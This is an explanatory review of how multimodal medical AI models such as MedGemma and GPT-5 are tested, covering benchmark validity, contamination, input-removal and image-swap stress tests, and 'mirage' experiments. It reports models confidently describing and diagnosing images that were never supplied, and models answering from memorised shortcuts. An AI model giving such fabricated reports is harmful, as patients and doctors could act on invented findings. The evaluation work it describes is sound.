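# From Benchmark Scores to Clinical Use: Safety, Equity and Bias Testing for Multimodal Medical AI

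## What multimodal medical models are and what clinical readiness means

A multimodal medical model is an AI system that takes at least two kinds of patient data, such as a scan and a written history, and produces a medical answer or report. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues, 2026) defines a modality as a distinct type of medical information about a patient. Examples include X-rays, skin photographs, pathology slides, clinicians' notes, laboratory values and heart tracings. Models combine modalities because each leaves something out. For example, an MRI scan may show that a brain has changed shape but not the molecular process behind the change. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Alfattni, 2026) notes that radiologists already weigh the image along with the reason for the scan, the patient's history, earlier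 examinations and laboratory results.

Multimodal models now score highly on many public test sets, but whether one is ready for a clinic depends on what the clinic wants to use it for.

### How a model gets from pixels to an answer

Google's MedGemma is a convenient example because anyone can download the models and Google has published much of the method. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the first generation, released in 2025. That generation includes two multimodal versions, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each combines a 400-million-parameter image encoder, MedSigLIP, with a language model from Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 family.

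The encoder takes a square image of 896 by 896 pixels, divides it into small patches and computes a list of numbers that represents their contents. A connecting layer condenses these numbers into image tokens, which have the same format as the word fragments, or text tokens, that a language model normally takes in. According to figures in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), 85 images take up 21,760 tokens, or 256 each. The language model then receives a single sequence that mixes the image tokens with the text of the question and the patient's history, and it generates its answer one token at a time. For example, the input might be 256 tokens for a photograph of a mole, followed by a sentence about the patient's age and a question about whether a dermatologist should see the mole.

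Training teaches the image encoder and the language model to work together. Google began with SigLIP, a general encoder that had learned to match images with their captions, and trained it further on millions of medical images paired with text. Medical data made up only 2% of the training mixture, so that the encoder would keep its general abilities. Google then trained the language model further so that it could readapt to the altered encoder, with medical images making up about 12% of the mixture. Finally, the model learned to imitate a larger model's answers to medical questions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, improved its handling of images.

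One older way to combine patient data is what Alfattni calls late fusion, in which separate models each make a prediction from one kind of data and a further step merges the predictions. Such a system overlooks relationships between the inputs, but an auditor can inspect its parts one by one. MedGemma mixes image and text inside the language model, which lets the patient's history change the meaning of a shadow on an X-ray but makes it harder to tell where an answer came from. The design does not force the answer to depend on the image tokens, and a language model can produce a plausible reply from the text alone.

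Preprocessing discards some information before the language model receives an image. MedGemma 1.5, the version that added CT and MRI volumes, converts each volume into a stack of slices because its encoder handles only flat colour images. For CT, it assigns three ranges of tissue density to the red, green and blue channels. The developers capped the stack at 85 slices per query, and the software samples larger studies at even intervals. A chest CT can have several hundred slices, so a small nodule might appear only in slices that the model never receives. For pathology slides, the software draws a random sample of at most 126 tissue patches. These are sensible ways to save memory, but a tester who knows only that the model "accepts CT" would be unaware of them.

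Models receive written records as text or as images of documents such as laboratory reports. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced MedGemma 2 on December 3 in *Introducing MedGemma 2*. According to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), this model can also write database queries to retrieve a patient's history, write code that computes a clinical score, and cite passages from medical literature or a hospital's own guidelines. If a query retrieves the wrong part of the record, the answer can be wrong even when the model correctly interprets all the information it has.

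### Generalist models and single-task devices

General-purpose models can also do this kind of work without being trained specifically for medicine. Google compared MedGemma 1.5 with its general-purpose models Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, on X-rays, skin images, pathology and records. Sellergren and colleagues also included OpenAI's o3 in comparisons on medical questions, some with images. General-purpose systems have also reached care providers as products. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes work with healthcare organisations on authorisation requests, referrals and discharge planning, through products that include ChatGPT for Healthcare.

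All of these are generalist models, meant for many medical tasks. The standard example of a single-task device is a neural network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye from diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Nawaz and colleagues count this among the tasks on which models with one kind of input have matched specialists. Testing such a device is laborious but well defined. Testers collect retinal photographs from suitable patients, obtain a reliable diagnosis for each, and count how often the device's result matches the diagnosis.

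No such list of cases can be complete for a generalist model. Google tells developers they may pursue any use within its licence terms. In *A data-centric perspective on designing AI foundation models for healthcare*, Al Jorf, Piechowski-Jozwiak and Shamout (2026) observe that this versatility makes such models hard to regulate, because their clinical effects are difficult to foresee once developers have adapted them to new tasks and institutions.

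Google's results from April 2026 give little reason to expect a model that scores well on several tasks to do well on the rest. Gemini 3 Pro answered 95.1% of exam-style questions correctly, compared with 69.1% for the small MedGemma 1.5. But on grading retinal photographs, MedGemma 1.5 scored 76.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 63.4%. MedGemma's retinal score is somewhat inflated because its training included photographs from the same source as the test. Even so, a hospital that chose between the two on exam scores would pick the weaker model for grading retinal photographs.

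Evidence about one version of a model also can't be safely applied to the next. MedGemma 1.5 improved on its predecessor of the same size in most areas, but its score on one set of radiology image questions fell from 72.3 to 59.8. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* also notes that changing the prompt sometimes affected scores significantly. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small model's score on the exam-style questions rose to 82.3% with MedGemma 2. Google has also released a compressed version of that model for phones, and Faisal notes that the company has published no accuracy figures for it.

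Free text is harder to test. A retinopathy device gives one of a few possible answers, whereas a generated X-ray report may identify the main finding, leave out a second one and invent a third. Alfattni therefore wants tests of factual accuracy, omissions, expressed uncertainty and usability in addition to the usual classification scores. Different methods can give very different impressions of the same model. MedGemma's reports scored about 30 out of 100 on an automatic measure of how well they matched the clinical content of the originals, but expert readers judged that 81% of its reports would lead to the same clinical decision as the original or a better one.

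### Readiness as a claim about one intended use

Clinical readiness means having enough evidence that a model is safe and useful for a stated intended use, which covers the task, patients, users and setting it is offered for. A generalist model therefore cannot be clinically ready as a whole. Google takes much the same position on its own model, MedGemma. Google DeepMind's *High-dimensional medical imaging* presents it as a starting point that developers must validate and adapt for their specific use, and warns that its outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment.

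A usable statement of intended use is narrow, for example "to detect diabetic retinopathy that needs referral, in retinal photographs of adults with diabetes, taken by nurses in primary care, with an eye specialist reviewing every positive result." Al Jorf and colleagues advise developers to define the patients as a clinical trial would, by age, diagnosis, severity, other illnesses and earlier treatment. The task needs an equally careful definition. Nawaz and colleagues distinguish screening, which looks for people at risk in a large population, from diagnosis, which establishes whether a patient with symptoms has a disease, and triage, which ranks patients by urgency. The same model could examine the same chest X-ray for all three purposes, but a missed case or a false alarm would have different consequences in each.

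Once a model's intended use is specified, calling it ready means making three claims: its output is accurate, it stays accurate for the patients and setting where it will be used, and using it improves care. Showing one does not establish the next, and most published evidence concerns the first.

### Measuring accuracy

Testers measure a model's accuracy against a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or judgement they treat as correct, such as a biopsy result or the agreed view of several radiologists. Four measures describe how well a model sorts patients into ill and healthy.

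Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags as ill. The false-negative rate is the share of ill people whom it calls healthy, so the two always add up to 100%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the model calls healthy. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill. A doctor with a positive result knows the model's output but not the patient's true condition, so positive predictive value fits the doctor's position better than sensitivity, which is calculated only among people who are ill.

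Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no, so someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The area is useful for comparing models, but a clinic has to work at one threshold and cannot tell from the area how many patients the model misses there. Al Jorf and colleagues add that a single figure for a whole population can hide poor performance in part of it.

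The choice of reference standard can matter as much as the choice of model. Sellergren and colleagues tested the smaller MedGemma on two sets from the same public collection of chest X-rays, using F1, a score that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. The model scored 88.9 on the first set, where radiologists had settled the labels and the testers had excluded uncertain and missing ones. It scored 40.5 on the second, where an uncertain or missing label counted as the absence of disease. The X-rays also differ between the sets, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but a hospital could not predict from either score alone how the model would perform on its wards.

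### The same model in a different place

External validation means testing a model on patients from places that supplied no development data. It can reveal whether the model has adapted to one hospital's scanners, record-keeping habits or mix of patients. Testing on held-back cases from the development hospital is good practice, but it does not show how the model performs elsewhere.

A new setting can change what a result means even if the model performs exactly as before. For example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used to test 1,000 people in each of two settings. Half the people are ill in the first setting, perhaps a specialist clinic or a test set with balanced classes, while 2% are ill in the second, a screening programme.

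| | Half are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 2 |
| Healthy and flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Healthy and cleared | 450 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500 = 90% | 18 of 116 = 15.5% |

The healthy group in the screening programme is so large that a 10% error rate within it produces 98 false alarms, which swamp the 18 correct ones. In general,

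positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of the tested people who are ill. To bring the figure back to 90% in the screening programme without changing sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.8%.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this, because the model is right about 900 people out of 1,000 in both settings. In the screening programme, a model that called everyone healthy would be right about 980 people but would find nobody who was ill. Negative results, however, are more reliable where disease is rare. Of the 884 people the model clears in the screening programme, only two are ill, compared with 50 of 500 in the clinic. A tool might therefore help to rule out a disease even if its positive results are too unreliable to confirm it.

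The example favors the model by holding sensitivity and specificity constant. In practice, both tend to vary with the patients being tested. People who come for screening often have earlier and milder disease than people a doctor has already referred, and mild disease is usually harder to detect.

### Whether using it improves care

Even if the model keeps its accuracy in the screening programme, it produces 116 referrals for every 1,000 people, 98 of them unnecessary. That may be acceptable for finding 18 cases if the follow-up is a second look at a photograph. If the follow-up is an invasive biopsy, or if the local eye clinic has a year-long waiting list, the programme could do more harm than good. The benefit also depends on what would have happened without the model, since a correct flag adds little when the radiologist would have noticed the finding anyway.

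Alfattni warns against studies that give a model the final radiology report and then ask it to predict the diagnosis from the same examination. The model may score very well, but clinicians need help before that report exists. Alfattni's review covers 111 publications, which a single reviewer selected. In these publications, work on model design was further along than external validation, prospective studies (which follow patients forward from the start of the test) or measurement of effects on workflow and patients. Sellergren and colleagues call their benchmark results only the first step towards showing that MedGemma is useful in practice.

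## Benchmark scores and what public test sets measure

Developers usually compare multimodal medical models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with reference answers. Benchmarks differ so much that a score means little unless the reader knows what the questions require.

### How the benchmarks work

Two of the best-known image benchmarks reuse teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question includes a short description of a patient, one or more images such as a scan or skin photograph, and several possible answers. The score is the percentage of correct answers. In the NEJM set, the text may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

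VQA-RAD, from 2018, has 204 radiology images, and each question concerns only one of them. ReXVQA consists of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. MedXpertQA-MM is closer to clinical work because a case can include several images. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedXpertQA-MM has about 2,800 images but that few of its questions combine different kinds of evidence, such as a scan and a laboratory result.

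Scoring is more complicated when the model has to write its own answer. In one hospital case from *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a patient's small bowel is swollen because of an inherited protein deficiency. The model receives the patient's history and images and lists five diagnoses, most likely first. Radiologists award 1 point for "angioedema" (the type of swelling), 2 if the answer adds either the location or the cause, and 3 if it adds both. They multiply each diagnosis's points by a weight that falls from 1.0 for the first diagnosis to 0.2 for the fifth, and the highest result is the score for the case. A model that listed "angioedema" first and the complete diagnosis third would get 1.8, because 3 × 0.6 is more than 1 × 1.0.

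### What the questions require

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) object that researchers build medical benchmarks from licensing exam questions without establishing that these represent real clinical tasks. An exam score is good evidence of clinical ability for a medical graduate, who has also spent years with patients, but weaker evidence for a model. Multiple-choice questions also help the model by giving it a short list of diagnoses that includes the right one, which it would not have in a clinic.

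Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, built a benchmark called BRIDGE from patient records, case reports and consultations. Models did worse on it than on exam questions, according to Medical Economics (2026), and the researchers attribute the drop to the nuanced language of health care.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), three board-certified clinicians scored each image benchmark from 1 to 3 on ten scales. Five scales concerned reasoning, such as how many steps a question takes and whether the answer would affect treatment. The other five concerned the images, such as how closely one has to look at them and whether the question could be answered without them. Agreement between the raters ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

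The table sets their ratings beside the scores of GPT-5, which had the highest score, or shared it, on every benchmark listed except PMC-VQA.

| Benchmark | Reasoning demand | Dependence on the image | GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | High | High | 80.9% |
| JAMA | High | Low | 86.6% |
| VQA-RAD | Low | High | 67.9% |
| PMC-VQA | Low | High | 58.9% |
| OmniMedVQA | Low | Low | 87.4% |

GPT-5 scored above 86% on both benchmarks that depend little on the image and lower on all three that depend on it heavily. Its scores did not consistently fall as the reasoning got harder, and it did better on difficult NEJM cases than on simple VQA-RAD questions. Five benchmarks are too few to settle the cause, and differences in marking may contribute. Still, the JAMA score is weak evidence that GPT-5 can help a hospital read scans, because the model lost fewer than four points on that set when Gu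 and colleagues withheld the images. On ReXVQA, a model that received only text has taken first place.

Gu and colleagues also tested how well models write chest X-ray reports, scoring them from 0 to 1 on how closely the findings in the generated reports matched those in the originals. GPT-5 scored 0.140, slightly below the older GPT-4o at 0.153, although it had beaten GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions. MedVersa, a model for medical images, scored 0.273. An average over these benchmarks would hide such reversals, so Gu and colleagues want developers to report results separately, according to what each benchmark requires, and to choose benchmarks that suit the intended use.

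The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Models released in 2026 probably score higher, but the clinicians rated the questions, so their ratings remain relevant whichever model is tested.

### Familiar questions and crowded scores

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Many journal questions and teaching cases have been online for years, and developers train models on large amounts of web text. Gu and colleagues point out that a model can therefore memorise test items without anyone intending to cheat. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can seldom tell how much contamination has raised its score.

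A second problem is saturation, when the leading models all score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Models can still improve on the NEJM set, but the leading scores are already close. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each answered 601 of 743 questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 594. A different selection of cases could easily reverse this seven-question difference.

Models score closer to the maximum on text-only exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a study in which Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT came first with 88.0%, ahead of Gemini with 79.3% and Claude with 77.0%,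 an order that the exam could not have predicted.

### Teaching cases and hospital cases

Wu and colleagues built RadM-Bench to test whether results on public teaching cases carry over to routine work. It has 720 radiology cases, divided equally among nine specialties. Half are English-language cases from Eurorad, a public teaching collection. The other half come from daily practice at one Chinese hospital between 2022 and 2024, with histories in Chinese. The hospital had not published these cases, so models are less likely to have been trained on them.

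The study appeared in August 2026 but tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. None reached an average of 1.5 out of 3 on either half. A model that put the general disease first in every case but never gave its location or cause would average 1. Wu and colleagues report no scores for doctors on the same cases, so the results do not show how far the models were behind radiologists.

These are the average scores of the four commercial models:

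| Model | Teaching cases, history only | Teaching cases, with images | Hospital cases, history only | Hospital cases, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Wu and colleagues write that GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash all did worse on the hospital cases than on the public teaching cases. But their figures for cases with images show a clear drop for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small one for GPT-4o and none for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two large open models from China scored higher on the hospital cases, InternVL3-78B by 0.75 to 0.48 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 0.71 to 0.59. On the teaching cases, o3 scored more than twice as high as InternVL3-78B, but the two were almost level on the hospital cases, so a hospital that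 relied on the public cases would have greatly overestimated o3's advantage.

Contamination might explain o3's drop, but Wu and colleagues did not check whether models had memorised the teaching cases, which also differ from the hospital cases in other ways. Given only the history, all four commercial models did slightly better on the hospital cases, where the histories were about twice as long. Adding images helped them less on those cases, perhaps because a typical hospital case had two images and a typical teaching case had six. Rare diseases also made up 46% of the teaching cases but 9% of the hospital cases.

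Language is a less likely explanation. Wu and colleagues used another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, to translate the Chinese histories into English, and then repeated the test. All ten models scored lower on the translations, nine of them by a statistically significant margin, and o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40. This gives some reassurance that the Chinese text was not lowering their scores, but it does not show that the models work better in Chinese, because the translation may have lost clinical detail.

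Scores depended strongly on the type of image input. Adding selected images to the history improved every model's score by 20% to 139%. For the hospital cases, however, a radiologist had picked those images from the full scan. Wu and colleagues also supplied whole CT and MRI scans as long sequences of frames. When they included every frame, all eight models that could take the input scored 5% to 31% lower than with the selected images. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 0.54, the same as its score with no images.

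Finding the slices that matter is part of a radiologist's job, so a benchmark made of selected images omits some of the task. The whole-scan test was also limited, because its frames came from compressed video with fixed contrast settings. A radiologist can adjust the contrast and scroll back and forth, and a model able to do the same might score higher.

### Listing diagnoses and choosing between them

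Doctors with a difficult case often list the diseases that could explain it, then use the evidence to settle on one. Chen and colleagues built the MEDSYN benchmark to test these two steps separately. It contains 398 English cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 54 Chinese cases from the National Medical Journal of China. The average case has more than eight images and about four kinds of evidence, such as scans, laboratory results and microscope slides. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models on the benchmark, and two senior physicians worked through the English cases.

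The physicians' lists included the correct diagnosis in 77.1% of cases, and the physicians chose it from a set of options in 72.1%. GPT-5.2 listed the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians, in 88.6% of cases, but chose it in only 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 made the correct final choice more often than any other model, in 64.6% of cases, and listed the correct diagnosis in 84.9%.

Poor reading of images accounts for much of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues replaced the images with experts' written descriptions, the accuracy of GPT-5.2's final choices rose from 60.5% to 75.1%, slightly above the physicians' score on the original cases.

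The design of the test may exaggerate the gap. Clinicians reviewed the wrong options, but GPT-5 generated them from its own list of plausible diagnoses, so they might mislead a related model more often than a doctor. GPT-5 also marked the lists, and might have scored answers phrased like its own too highly. Neither effect would easily explain a 20-point gap for Claude, which comes from a different company. Contamination is possible here too, since the cases come from journals and go back to 2015.

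These results are more encouraging for a hospital that wants a tool to suggest diagnoses a doctor might have overlooked than for one that wants a tool to decide which diagnosis is right. They also apply mainly to English. GPT-5.2's lists included the correct diagnosis for only 66.0% of the Chinese cases, although these 54 cases came from a different journal and are limited evidence for comparing languages.

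### Why benchmarks are still useful

Researchers found most of these weaknesses with benchmarks, which let them give many models the same cases and mark the answers the same way, at far less cost than a clinical trial and with no risk to patients. Anyone with access to the questions can repeat the test on a new model. The scores also reflect some real progress. Gu and colleagues are critical of benchmarks, but they found that newer models also did modestly better under stricter conditions designed to remove misleading cues.

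Researchers at Stanford University have spent several years making the tests more like clinical work. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes three early datasets, EHRSHOT, INSPECT and MedAlign, that follow patients' records over time. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) presents a later project, which starts from a list of what clinicians do, including planning treatment, writing notes and communicating with patients. The team worked with 29 clinicians to define 121 tasks. In a sample item from Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, the model reads a note about a patient who once needed a transfusion after a serious bleed, and must calculate a standard bleeding-risk score. Its answer must exactly match the reference answer, "4".

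Stanford's MedAgentBench, described in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, tests AI agents, which carry out a series of actions, in a simulated patient-record system. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, argue that existing agent benchmarks mostly test recall, single actions or what an agent intends to do, without checking that it did so. Their benchmark tests agents on physicians' tasks in a working record system. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, want such tests to cover reasoning, safety during the task and use of resources as well as the final output, so that an agent would lose marks for ordering needless scans even if it reached the right diagnosis.

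Realistic tests are harder to share. Much of MedHELM relies on restricted data. The restrictions protect patients and limit contamination, but they prevent outsiders from rerunning the full benchmark. Wu and colleagues have released their hospital cases so that others can test newer models, but future models may be trained on them.

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues for using benchmarks only to find promising models or methods, never to justify putting one into use. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. On this view, a hospital might use published scores to narrow ten candidate models to two, then test those two on its own patients' scans.

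## Experiments that remove, swap or reorder the inputs

A benchmark score counts correct answers, however the model reached them. A model might identify a skin disease from the photograph, from the patient's age and symptoms, because the question was in its training data, or because the other options look unlikely. Stress tests help distinguish between these explanations by changing the input in a controlled way and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

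Gu and colleagues rated how much each benchmark depends on its images and also ran six stress tests. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025 or earlier.

### Taking the image away

The simplest test is to ask the same questions without the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell 15 percentage points on the NEJM set and 10 on the JAMA set.

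The scores without images are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because many of the cases include a history and a good doctor can often name a disease from a description. Using the history is legitimate, and a model that ignored it would be worse at the job. *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*, a review, describes several studies of public eye cases in which models were much more accurate with the full clinical information than with the image alone. The removal test shows that the text is enough to answer many questions, but not that a model ignores the image when it has one.

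Gu and colleagues therefore hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would score about 20%, but without images GPT-5 and o3 both scored 37.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%. GPT-5 answered 66 questions correctly, compared with about 35 expected from guessing, which is far too many to be explained by chance.

The text of one of these questions contains only a request for the diagnosis and five options: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all chose the correct answer, dermatomyositis, without the image. They must have used a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data without being medical evidence for it. They may have memorised the published question, or learned that dermatomyositis, which causes distinctive rashes, often appears in picture quizzes.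 The test does not show which shortcut they used, but neither would help a patient.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer and asked for the image or a description of it. The scoring counted these replies as failures, but they would be the right response in a clinic. But when Gu and colleagues removed the image from a question about a brain malformation, GPT-4o did not decline and instead diagnosed a subdural haematoma, a bleed beneath the skull.

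### Changing the answer options

Shuffling the five answer options should not change a model's score. On the 175 questions without their images, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's stayed the same. Gu and colleagues conclude that models had relied partly on an option's position in the list, as they might if they had memorised a question along with its answer letter.

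The evidence for this is weak. GPT-5's drop amounts to ten questions, and the same shuffle raised its score by eight questions, from 66.3% to 70.9%, when it had the images. Gu and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the image when cues in the text weaken, but chance could explain both changes. With images present, shuffling lowered the score of only one of the five models, o4-mini, by 3.4 points.

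Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. Gu and colleagues kept the correct answer and swapped between one and four of the others for different diagnoses. These are GPT-5's scores on the 175 questions:

| Wrong options replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

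Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance, so the original wrong options must have been helping it. It may have remembered them from the published question. Question writers can also give away the answer by making each wrong option resemble the right one in some way, because the right option then has the most in common with the others.

When GPT-5 had the image, its score rose as new options replaced the original ones, presumably because it could rule out the new ones more easily by looking. Having the image raised its score by 29 points with the original options and by 71 points with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence in the study that the models use images, since a model that ignored them could not have scored higher with them.

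Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with "unknown". A model without the image should choose "unknown", which would lower its score because the scoring still counted the diagnosis as the correct answer. Instead, GPT-5's score rose to 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 45.7%. A model that ruled out "unknown" and guessed among the other four options would improve similarly.

### Swapping the image

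The fifth test keeps the text unchanged but replaces the image with one showing a disease listed among the wrong answer options, so the correct answer changes. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 NEJM questions. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5% and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

Gu and colleagues take the drops in accuracy as a sign that the models had learned to link familiar images with answers without really understanding what the images showed. But GPT-5 gave the answer that matched the new image about half the time, whereas a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and got almost everything wrong.

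The substitute images may also have been harder to read. A medical journal had chosen the originals to teach a diagnosis, while Gu and colleagues found the replacements through Google Image Search. They looked for images that resembled the originals and checked by hand that each matched its disease label. In one example, they replaced an image of a brain malformation with one of a cerebral aneurysm, a bulging blood vessel in the brain. All five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. Memory of the original question can't explain this, because Paget disease was neither the old answer nor the new one.

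Another example fits the shortcut explanation better. When Gu and colleagues replaced the dermatomyositis image with one of porphyria, four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis, though they might have confused two diseases that affect the skin. A panel of doctors could resolve much of this uncertainty by answering the same 40 questions with the substitute images. If the doctors also scored about 50%, the fall in the models' scores would be weak evidence that they rely on shortcuts.

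### Checking the explanations

The sixth test concerns the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Doctors might hope to use this reasoning to check whether the model used the right information. Gu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the NEJM and VQA-RAD questions for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points.

They also read the models' explanations and found three kinds of failure. Some explanations supported a correct answer with features that were not in the image. Others started from a misreading of the image and built on it, so that more reasoning made the mistake worse. A third group went through the image region by region, but the steps did not lead to the answer. These examples don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that a sensible explanation is not proof that the model read the scan.

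### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as a model's confident description of an image that nobody supplied. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an answer about something real. A model can produce a mirage and still give a correct answer.

The Stanford team built Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about missing images, with ten questions in each of 20 medical and general categories. One example is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 checked the responses, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

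The responses can be very specific. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a non-existent chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke on the left side of the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in convincing anatomical detail.

An instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Developers often include such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. The researchers sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, which hospital software would also use. Models noticed the missing image more often in the ordinary chat apps, but this advantage largely disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

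To find out which diseases models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image without providing them: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

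This experiment tested one model, and the prompt pushed it towards an answer by claiming that an image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis. The results therefore do not show how often a failed upload would lead to a false diagnosis in practice. They do show that a model with no image can report a disease rather than a harmless "normal". A patient whose photograph failed to upload could be told that a mole looks like cancer, and neither the patient nor the doctor would see anything odd in the reply.

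Software can prevent some of these errors by checking that a file has arrived before sending the question. Asadi and colleagues also describe a companion study of a system for heart images. The system compares a model's original answer with the answers it gives when the question is reworded and the image is removed. If the answers are too similar, the system treats the original as suspect. Asadi and colleagues report that this cut the system's mirage rate to zero without reducing its diagnostic accuracy.

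### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues use a simple ratio to measure how much of a benchmark score survives without images:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

Based on Gu and colleagues' figures, GPT-5's mirage score is 67.56 ÷ 80.89, or about 84%, on the NEJM questions and 82.91 ÷ 86.59, or about 96%, on the JAMA questions.

The ratio is flawed because it includes correct guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of five-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 5. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both accuracies before dividing makes it possible to compare what the model knows with and without images. For GPT-5 on the NEJM questions, this gives (67.56 − 20) ÷ (80.89 − 20), or about 78%.

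The correction matters more when scores are low. The next table shows corrected scores for the 175 NEJM questions that need the image and for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option questions. Asadi and colleagues report MedXpertQA-MM scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models.

| Model and questions | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
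| GPT-5, all NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5, NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

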